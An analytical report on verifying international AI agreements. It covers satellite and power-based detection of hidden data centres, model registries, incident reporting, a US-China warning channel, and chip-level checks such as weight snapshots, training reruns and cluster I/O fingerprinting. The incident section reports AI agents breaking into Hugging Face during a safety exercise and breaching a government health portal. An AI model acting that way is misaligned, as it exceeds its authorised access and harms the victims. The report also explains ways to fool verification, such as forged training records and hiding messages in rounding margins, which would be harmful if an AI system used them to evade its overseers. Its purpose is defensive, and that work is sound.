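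Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above 10 MW are mostly visible. They rely heavily on a small test, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence that small sites are invisible, because a program that recognises half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that the 10 MW line rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

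An analyst who looks only for cooling equipment could miss even a site well above 10 MW. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

### What Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's survey is the best public test of how much outsiders can find. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes its launch in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. A year later it covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten used an older figure of 15%, so their account of what public research can find was out of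 date by the end of the year.

The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly covers the United States. It says that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant compute. The 46% also does not show that Epoch AI could find a secret site. Its searches usually begin with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and a government hiding a data centre would try not to leave such leads. For example, Epoch AI's researchers read in the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, then looked through satellite images of the county until they saw freshly cleared land.

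Without leads, analysts would have to search whole countries. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial satellite images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, covering an area the size of China once would cost over $140 million. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings, so analysts could use them to decide where to buy sharper ones. This method would miss a cluster installed in an existing building.

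### Electricity, permits and purchases

A data centre in an ordinary-looking building may still stand out by its electricity use. Its demand is high and fairly steady, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. An analyst looking for steady loads above 10 MW would flag many of them.

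Ordinary data centres complicate the search further. In a 2023 study, Pilz and Heim estimated with 70% confidence that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 MW. They thought this was probably an undercount because they lacked data on many Chinese sites and on data centres that companies run for themselves. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 exceeded 0.1 MW. These figures cover data centres of every kind, so an analyst who finds one still does not know whether it contains AI chips.

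Utilities hold the electricity records, and a foreign government usually cannot see them without the host's cooperation. A site that generates its own power may not appear in them. National totals are easier to obtain, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that economists have used energy consumption to question China's reported growth. But national totals are too coarse to reveal a single data centre, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, roughly 0.01% of the electricity China generates.

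Data centres in the United States normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the owner's name, the number of buildings and even blueprints. But permit rules vary by location, many governments don't publish permits, and plans change after a permit is issued. The documents may also not show who is behind a project. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that developers often operate through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible.

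Company announcements are also unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements about data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with satellite images and found inconsistencies at both. If companies with nothing to hide publish timetables that don't match construction progress, a mismatch alone is poor evidence of a violation.

Suppliers are better placed to report, since a data centre needs much more than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the records of companies that sell specialised components, which could reveal a site even if its chips were never registered. Wasil and colleagues also suggest using customs and bank records. A country that imports far more AI hardware than its declared sites can use would have to explain the difference. However, customs records don't cover hardware a country makes itself, and shell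 companies can hide who is paying.

Investigators also need to look inside the sites they already know about. The IAEA compares the design of a nuclear plant with the finished building, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes similar checks to make sure a declared data centre has no hidden room with undeclared chips.

### When the owner is hiding

Most of the evidence on satellites and electricity concerns sites whose owners did not try to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tries to conceal them, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They call their own treatment of concealment under-researched. Chip records set only a loose upper limit on hidden computing power, because perhaps a million chips have no known owner.

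Employees, contractors and neighbours may know about a data centre that a state has disguised well enough to hide it from imagery. Wasil and colleagues recommend secure reporting channels, legal protection and payment for verified information. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants a share of the resulting penalties. In 2016, Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement over its misuse of customers' money, and the three people who had exposed the misuse later received $83 million between them.

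Splitting a large site into many small ones makes each harder to detect, but it also increases the number of people who could reveal the operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network of tens of thousands of small sites and argues that its operators could never be sure that all the technicians who set up and maintained them would stay silent. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that a state could evade detection just by making its sites smaller. The argument is weaker for a violation that needs only a dozen sites and a few loyal engineers.

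Whistleblowing also works better in some places than others. An American bank employee can contact a domestic regulator and collect a reward. An engineer at a secret military site may have no safe way to reach a foreign inspector, and a reward is of little use to someone who cannot leave. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person so that employees don't have to make the first contact, but employees would still have to believe that their answers will stay confidential. Closed governments might therefore welcome an agreement that depended heavily on whistleblowers, because it would reveal less about them than about open societies.

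Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and collect measurements that private researchers cannot. But some of these methods are of limited use for finding undeclared data centres. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster's own network, so monitoring the internet connection would reveal little of it. Sensors that pick up the vibration or noise of cooling equipment have to be near the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American intelligence guidance that describes this kind of measurement as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

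An agency may also be unwilling to explain how it knows about a site, because the explanation could expose its source. Other governments then have to trust its claim without seeing the evidence. The agency can partly avoid this by sharing only the location, which others can examine with satellite images or a visit.

### Why most flagged buildings are innocent

Even an accurate search produces mostly false alarms when hidden sites are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold a forbidden cluster, and five of them do. Analysts use a method that flags 90% of hidden sites and 2% of other buildings. On average, they will flag 4.5 hidden sites and about 200 other buildings, so only about 2% of the flagged buildings will be hidden sites. If the country had no hidden sites, the method would still flag about 200 buildings, so a long list of flagged buildings is not evidence of cheating.

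A second source can shorten the list. The table assumes that it has the same accuracy as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Buildings that inspectors investigate | Hidden sites on the list | Innocent buildings on the list | Share of the list that is real | Chance that all five hidden sites are on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first source | 4.5 | 200 | 2% | 59% |
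| Flagged by both sources | 4.1 | 4 | 50% | 35% |
| Flagged by at least one source | 5.0 | 396 | 1% | 95% |

Requiring both sources to agree cuts the list from over 200 buildings to about eight, half of which are undeclared data centres, but makes missing a site more likely. Accepting a flag from either source produces a longer list and misses fewer sites, which makes sense if the next step is cheap, such as buying a sharper satellite image. Inspectors could run cheap checks on the longer list, then request visits, which host governments are likely to resist, only for buildings that still look suspicious.

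The calculation depends on the sources being independent, which is hard to achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten call visual and electrical evidence independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. But at 1 MW, some of their own examples of innocent buildings can look suspicious in both sources, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same kind of chillers as a small data centre and can also use power around the clock. If electricity records cleared only half of the 200 false alarms, 100 innocent buildings would remain on the list with about four hidden sites, so only about 4% of the list would be hidden data centres. A state that hides a site from satellites will probably try to disguise its electricity use as well, so the two sources may also miss the same sites.

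A tip from an employee or a supplier's delivery record adds more evidence because it depends little on how the building looks or how much power it uses. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal named after anti-money-laundering checks, would link building permits, electricity and water use, job advertisements and satellite images in one system. This would help analysts notice, for example, that a company hiring data-centre technicians had also leased a warehouse with a large new grid connection. But several of those records could have the same innocent explanation, such as a new cold-storage depot, so they should not count as separate evidence.

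The false-alarm rate deserves at least as much research as the detection rate. In the example, perfect detection by the first source would leave the share of flagged sites that are real at about 2%, while cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 18%. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give a false-alarm rate for the classifier they cite. Governments could measure one before signing an agreement by testing their methods on known hospitals, cold stores, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres. They would then know roughly how many innocent buildings each search would flag and how many visits to negotiate.

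## Registering models, training runs and incidents

Inspectors who find thousands of working AI chips in an undeclared building cannot tell what the owner has trained just by looking at the chips. They need a record of reported models and training runs to check against. A model registry, an official list of AI models with facts that their developers must file, could provide that record. Several governments now collect part of this information, nearly all of it from the developers.

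### The first proposals

In 2023 governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose about their most advanced models. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that any developer with a model slightly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 file a confidential description of its size, training methods, training data and known abilities. The model would stay with the company. Developers that filed false information could lose their registration, and nobody could legally deploy or use an unregistered model. Customers would therefore ask for proof of registration, which would give developers a commercial reason to file. Hadfield and her colleagues also assumed that most honest companies would comply, so officials could concentrate on those that did not.

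*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) set out a fuller design. The registry would record who developed a model, whether outsiders can download it, its number of parameters, its training compute and hardware, and the amount, type and source of its training data. It would also cover the model's general design and purpose, its security, its test results and how the developer monitors it after release. Developers would file before public release and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. They could group similar models into a family and keep full details only for the most capable models. Developers that failed to file would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. McKernon and colleagues left out licences and safety standards because they considered the available tests too immature to enforce.

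Both designs suit a government that wants to know what is on its market. A filing at release comes too late for an agreement that restricts training, because the model already exists. A company that uses a model only inside its own laboratories might never have to file. An international registry would need an entry when a developer plans a large training run, a second when the run ends and a third if the model is released.

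The United States came closest to such a registry under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Developers had to report planned and current training runs above the order's threshold, who owned the resulting models, how they protected those models, and what testers found when they tried to make the models misbehave. No existing model had reached the threshold when McKernon and colleagues published their proposal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no federal law or regulation now specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would change this have stalled in Congress.

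### What developers file now

The European Union has the nearest equivalent in force. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second condition matters because 100,000 H100s can pass the threshold in three days. A company plans its compute budget before a run begins, so the two weeks can start before training does.

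The Commission has to publish a list of these models, without trade secrets. Developers must also keep more detailed technical documentation on matters such as the model's design, data, compute and energy use, but they give it to the Commission's AI Office only on request.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. Officials could identify these companies because anyone can see when a public summary is missing. A missing confidential notification is much harder to spot, which is a good reason to publish at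 least the fact that a developer has filed.

China's filing duties depend mainly on whether a company offers a service to the public. Under rules announced in 2021, providers of algorithms that could influence public opinion must file their name, field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Generative AI services usually also need a security assessment and a filing before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes the names of services that have completed the process. There were 302 at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later.

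The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect a service's training data and algorithms as well as review its paperwork. But a developer that only releases a model for others to download may not count as offering a service to the public. Some of China's most capable models could therefore fall outside the filing rules when they are released, which is also when their developers lose control of them.

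California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above its compute threshold, but most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which neither registry proposal covered. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds a requirement to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator.

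The only international scheme is voluntary. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for it. Companies answer questions about how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking their accuracy. About 20 organisations filed in the first round. The reports describe each company's general practices and do not list its models or training runs.

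| Scheme | What triggers a filing | Main contents | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model above the compute threshold, offered in the EU | Notification, incident reports, technical documents on request | European Commission | List of models, summary of training data | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China | A service for the public in mainland China | Self-assessment, security assessment, algorithm details | Internet regulator | Names of services | Suspension of the service, small fines |
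| California SB 53 | A model above the compute threshold; most duties also depend on revenue | Safety framework, release report, incident reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Framework and release report | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Similar to California | Registration, safety framework, incident reports | Office in the financial regulator | Safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
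| OECD framework | The company volunteers | Answers about risk management | OECD | The answers | None |

The European fine is by far the largest. It could reach €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, while a violation in California would cost at most $1 million. A large developer could treat the Californian fine as a business expense, though it might worry more about bad publicity.

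*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A list of developers would be short and would not need a new entry for each model update. Officials could ask each company about all its work, including research it never intends to release. But a rule based on company size would miss a small firm or a government laboratory that rented a large cluster for a month. An international agreement would therefore need to list both developers and large training runs.

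### Reports from people other than the developer

Every filing in the table comes from the company it describes, so the company can easily leave out an awkward item, as Danish taxpayers can with self-reported income. Several other groups hold records that could show whether a filing is true.

Cloud providers know which customer rented which chips and for how long. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models. Such reports would be most useful if they went directly to the registry, before anyone suspected the customer. Staff could then look for large rentals with no matching entry in the registry. Providers earn money from these customers, so they would need to face penalties for failing to report them.

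Chip sellers can report who received the hardware, and power companies can report how much electricity a site used. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use. Officials could then compare the two figures. If a site imported 10,000 H100s but drew only 1 megawatt, which is too little to run them all, it would have to explain where the other chips were.

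Outside auditors can see what none of these companies can, such as a model's test results or the security around it. The Commission plans to do some of this work itself. It is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories and giving them continuing access to training. Zhao notes that current Chinese rules give no outside evaluator such a role.

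American testing is still voluntary, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that a company can withdraw from it at any time. It also describes how, in June 2026, another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and told officials who had not taken part in earlier tests of the model. The government then issued an export control order that in effect suspended access worldwide. Competitors can provide third-party reports, but they profit when a rival has to withdraw a product, so a registry that accepted their reports would need its own testers to confirm them.

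### New checks on rented chips

The largest recent experiment in customer checks grew out of export controls. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in nearby countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose as a result.

A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a year to reach 10²⁵.

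National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping anything. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. A data centre that refuses to identify its customers therefore risks losing its supply of chips. Similar pressure made foreign banks report on American account holders.

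The rule also applies to chips that have already been delivered. An owner needs permission to start serving restricted customers above the limit. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule also requires a licence for the chips themselves. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report on the buyer and its parent company, the destination, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. These reports contain much of what a chip register would need, but they do not have to include serial numbers, so officials could not use the reports to trace a particular chip.

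The customer checks don't cover what the customer trains. A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay within the limit at each one. No operator would know the total, and an authority could calculate it only by collecting reports from all ten.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge either. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Even if the rule survives, it gives one government information about its main rival's companies. China would want the same information about American customers before it accepted a similar rule in a treaty.

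### One filing, field by field

Suppose a company called Alder files an entry for a new model, Alder-3. The fields in the table follow the proposal by McKernon and colleagues, with training dates and incidents added.

| Field | Alder's entry | Evidence held by others | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alder Ltd, with a named contact | Company register | Yes |
| Hardware and dates | 20,000 H100s rented from one cloud provider, 1 March to 4 April | Provider's bills, chip register, electricity meter | Yes |
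| Training compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Provider's record of chip-hours | Only an upper limit |
| Size | 200 billion parameters | None | No |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens of web text and licensed books | Publishers' contracts | Only the book licences |
| Design | Transformer | None | No |
| Security | 40 employees can copy the model | None until an auditor visits | Only with access to Alder's systems |
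| Test results | Below the danger level in biology | An outside tester's own results | Yes, for the version tested |
| Availability | Not open to download | A leaked copy would disprove it | No |
| Incidents | None | A victim could disprove it | No |

Three of these entries (size, design and security) would be hard to confirm even partly from outside, and two more can only be disproved. The entries for hardware and compute depend heavily on the cloud provider, whose bills show 20,000 chips for 35 days, or 16.8 million chip-hours. At full speed those chips could have performed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Alder cannot have used more than that on this cluster. At 40% utilisation the total is 2.4 × 10²⁵. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives the same answer, but only Alder can supply the parameter and token counts.

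To stay below the European threshold, Alder could falsely report 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which are consistent with a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its bills would still show 16.8 million chip-hours, which would imply utilisation of only 15%. An inspector who noticed this could ask Alder why utilisation was so low. If Alder owned the data centre, there would be no bills, and the inspector would have to rely on the chip register and an electricity meter showing a load of about 14 megawatts before cooling.

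Alder could also train the model and file nothing. None of the checks in the table would then happen, because they all begin with an entry. The cloud provider's report would be the only document likely to reveal the run, so an agreement should require that report whether or not the customer files.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reports cover what happens when a model does not behave as its developer predicted in its filing. For systemic-risk models, the EU AI Act requires these reports without undue delay. California allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

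These duties faced an early test in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report in Europe, but legal commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required the report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

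The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that escapes from a test and is stopped before it does much harm may not meet the definition, although regulators could learn a great deal from it. Aviation authorities have long collected reports of near misses. The United States encourages such reports by waiving most penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar rule for AI would bring in more reports, but it would also let some careless developers escape a fine.

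Victims can also report incidents. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Victims have little reason to hide an attack from the authorities, but they may not know that an AI system carried it out. An incident registry should therefore accept reports of unexplained attacks and let its staff look for the source.

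*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the Commission finds their safeguards inadequate, it can fine them and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall a model. These powers give companies a reason to report incidents that others are likely to discover anyway, but may discourage reports of incidents that only the company knows about.

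### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says the system would need designated contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. He thinks it could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis and would not require the two governments to trust each other first.

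Beijing did not at first publicly endorse the US proposal for an AI security hotline, and American officials kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. The summit in Washington that week ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel, with the next exchange due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

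On 10 November Bessent again described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November focused on human control of military decisions.

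Experts also disagree about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. A lower threshold would give both governments practice using the channel, but it would also require each to admit more often that its companies had lost control of a system.

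The US and Chinese governments cannot warn each other about incidents they have not heard of. Triolo says both would first need domestic rules that require major AI companies to report incidents. Lee and Hedlin make the same point and note that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading American companies have signed, requires no reports to regulators and sets no deadlines. The Chinese government has broad power over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety testing. A company could therefore report an incident to one Chinese agency without the officials who staff the channel hearing about it.

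Even when a channel exists, the other side may also not answer. When American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Regular test messages and low-stakes notifications would show whether an AI channel works before a crisis. They would also give each side a record of what the other had claimed, but they would not verify anything, since a government could send a false account or stay silent.

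### Why national registries do not add up

If governments combined their lists, the result could still leave out Alder-3. Alder must notify the European Commission if it offers the model in the EU. It files nothing under Californian or New York law, because the training run falls below their compute thresholds. In China, it has to file if it runs a public service on the model, whatever the model's size, but perhaps not if it only releases the model for download. If Alder keeps the model for its own research, probably no government will list it.

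The lists also cover different things. Europe registers models, China registers services and New York will register developers. A model used in five Chinese services could appear five times on China's list, so nobody can add China's 346 filings to a European count of models. Triolo expected the US-China talks to begin with basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

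Even with shared definitions, officials would have trouble matching entries, because a company may file through subsidiaries with different names and sell the same model under several brands. Financial regulators had a similar problem in the 2008 crisis, when they struggled to work out which firms belonged to the same group. Governments responded with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for each company that takes part in financial transactions. AI developers could use these identifiers too.

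Each model would need its own identifier. A developer could file a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files, without revealing the files. An inspector with access to the model could recalculate the hash to confirm that the model was the registered version. Any change to the model produces a completely different hash, so each update would need a new entry that names the version it came from.

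The biggest gap is that no government has to share its AI registry filings with another, whereas tax authorities exchange banks' reports on foreign customers every year. Much of what AI registries hold is also confidential. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries could first align their forms, then recognise each other's registrations and eventually share one registry. Recognition would save companies work, but developers could choose to file where officials asked the fewest questions, so every country would depend on the least careful registry.

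## Checking what declared chips are used for

Even if governments shared all their registries, every chip was registered and no data centre was hidden, a state could still break a limit on training, because the same chips can run both permitted and prohibited work. Inspectors therefore need evidence that the declared computations took place as described and that the chips did nothing else.

### Snapshots and training records

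In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a large language model of the time), Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that much later work builds on. He assumes a developer that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, which fairly describes a state that wants to keep a treaty's benefits while breaking it.

During a large training run, each chip's memory holds a portion of the model's weights, the parameter values that change with every training step. Under the scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, copies this portion to the developer's own storage and calculates a hash of it. The hash stays on the chip or goes, signed, to a server that the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Inspectors can't reconstruct the model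 from the hash, but the developer can't later pass off different weights as the ones on the chip.

The developer keeps a training record containing the settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. The developer gives the inspectors only hashes of these files.

Inspectors then pick chips at random from the register, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes of model weights. For each hash, the developer must produce a record of the training that led to those weights. If the developer has no such record, the inspectors have found an undeclared run.

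A developer could also invent a record, so the inspectors rerun parts of it. They load one checkpoint, feed in the recorded data and check whether the computation produces the next checkpoint. To keep the files from leaking, they do this on a trusted cluster, a small group of isolated chips that both sides have checked. They can also use the cluster to test whether the data or the finished model breaks a rule.

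Shavit suggests taking a snapshot about every ten days on average, which gives a chip a 95% chance of logging at least one in a month of training. He estimated that catching any run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the world within 30 days, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year if there were ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The number grows as the limit falls, so the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty would need about 2,300 inspectors.

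Shavit acknowledges a large gap in the scheme. Scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and he found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer agreed to have monitored.

### How many segments to rerun

Alder-3, the hypothetical model from the registry example, used 20,000 H100s for 35 days, or 700,000 chip-days. Suppose its checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments, and Alder has faked 5% of the segments. As in the missing-chips calculation, the chance that 59 randomly chosen segments are all genuine is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so rerunning 59 segments gives the inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one fake.

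Those reruns repeat 5.9% of the original computation, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for 41 days. If Alder had divided the run into 10,000 shorter segments, 59 reruns would still be enough and would take four days, but Alder would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with 200 billion parameters, each checkpoint might take up 3 terabytes, so the total would rise from 3 to 30 petabytes.

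Rerunning randomly chosen segments of a training run is a poor way to find a single false one. If one segment in 1,000 is false, inspectors have to rerun 950 of them for a 95% chance of including it. A developer may need only one false segment, because it could use it to insert weights it had trained secretly elsewhere and then report the rest of the run honestly. Inspectors should therefore also rerun any segment in which the weights changed unusually fast, although a developer that expected this could spread the change over many segments.

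Forgery is the main unsolved problem. Shavit built on proof of learning, an earlier method that lets developers prove they trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool it. An arms-control inspector has a harder task, because a cheating developer knows the true record and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the training. Shavit suggests requiring developers to submit a hash of their data and settings before a run, and to start every run from weights generated by a known random procedure. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. These steps make forgery harder but don't rule it out. Developers also can't submit the data in advance for much reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data as it goes.

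Even if the reruns match the training records perfectly, the operator still has to account for the chip-hours that the recorded training didn't use. Alder rented 16.8 million chip-hours. If the reruns show that its recorded training needed 15 million, the other 1.8 million could have supplied 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft.

### Why honest reruns differ

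Chips keep only a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But if the chip first adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

An inspector who reran a computation and insisted on an exact match would accuse innocent developers, because honest reruns can give slightly different results. An AI chip adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions affects rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that this order often depends on how many requests the server is handling at that moment. Different types of chip also round differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that these small discrepancies can accumulate over a training run until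 an honest rerun ends with different weights.

Shavit proposes accepting any result within a small margin. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that an operator could exploit this margin by altering its software to hide extra computation and passing off the effects as rounding errors.

Recent work has tried to shrink the margin that inspectors must allow for numerical variation. In September 2025 the American company Thinking Machines Lab showed that software can add numbers in the same order however busy the server is. If the chip, model and software are the same, an inspector can then demand that a repeated computation match the original exactly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released similar software with its V4 model in April 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed, which suggests that exact repetition is practical in a large commercial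 service. For companies that use several kinds of chip, Karvonen and colleagues expect that inspectors will still need statistical tests, which tolerate ordinary numerical variation and flag anything larger. Inspectors might also simulate the original chip's rounding in software, though existing simulators cover only single components.

Nearly all of these results concern inference. Training is harder to repeat exactly, because each step depends on the previous one and a small trusted cluster has to divide the work differently than the original 20,000 chips did.

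### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network tap that would copy the data passing through every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the operator would store the traffic itself. Inspectors would later choose some of the hashes, and the operator would have to produce the original data in a trusted facility and rerun the computation that turned each input into its output.

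Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors. The device also uses random numbers that the two sides generate jointly to overwrite the parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule so nobody can signal through their timing.

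This design aims to keep an operator from exporting the results of a prohibited training run, though it would not stop the run itself. Rounding is the weak point here as well, because an operator can encode a message by choosing among outputs that all fall within the margin. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips are fully busy and the operator controls every output. Exact reruns would close most of this leak. An operator could also signal by faking hardware failures, but that would leak only about one kilobit a day.

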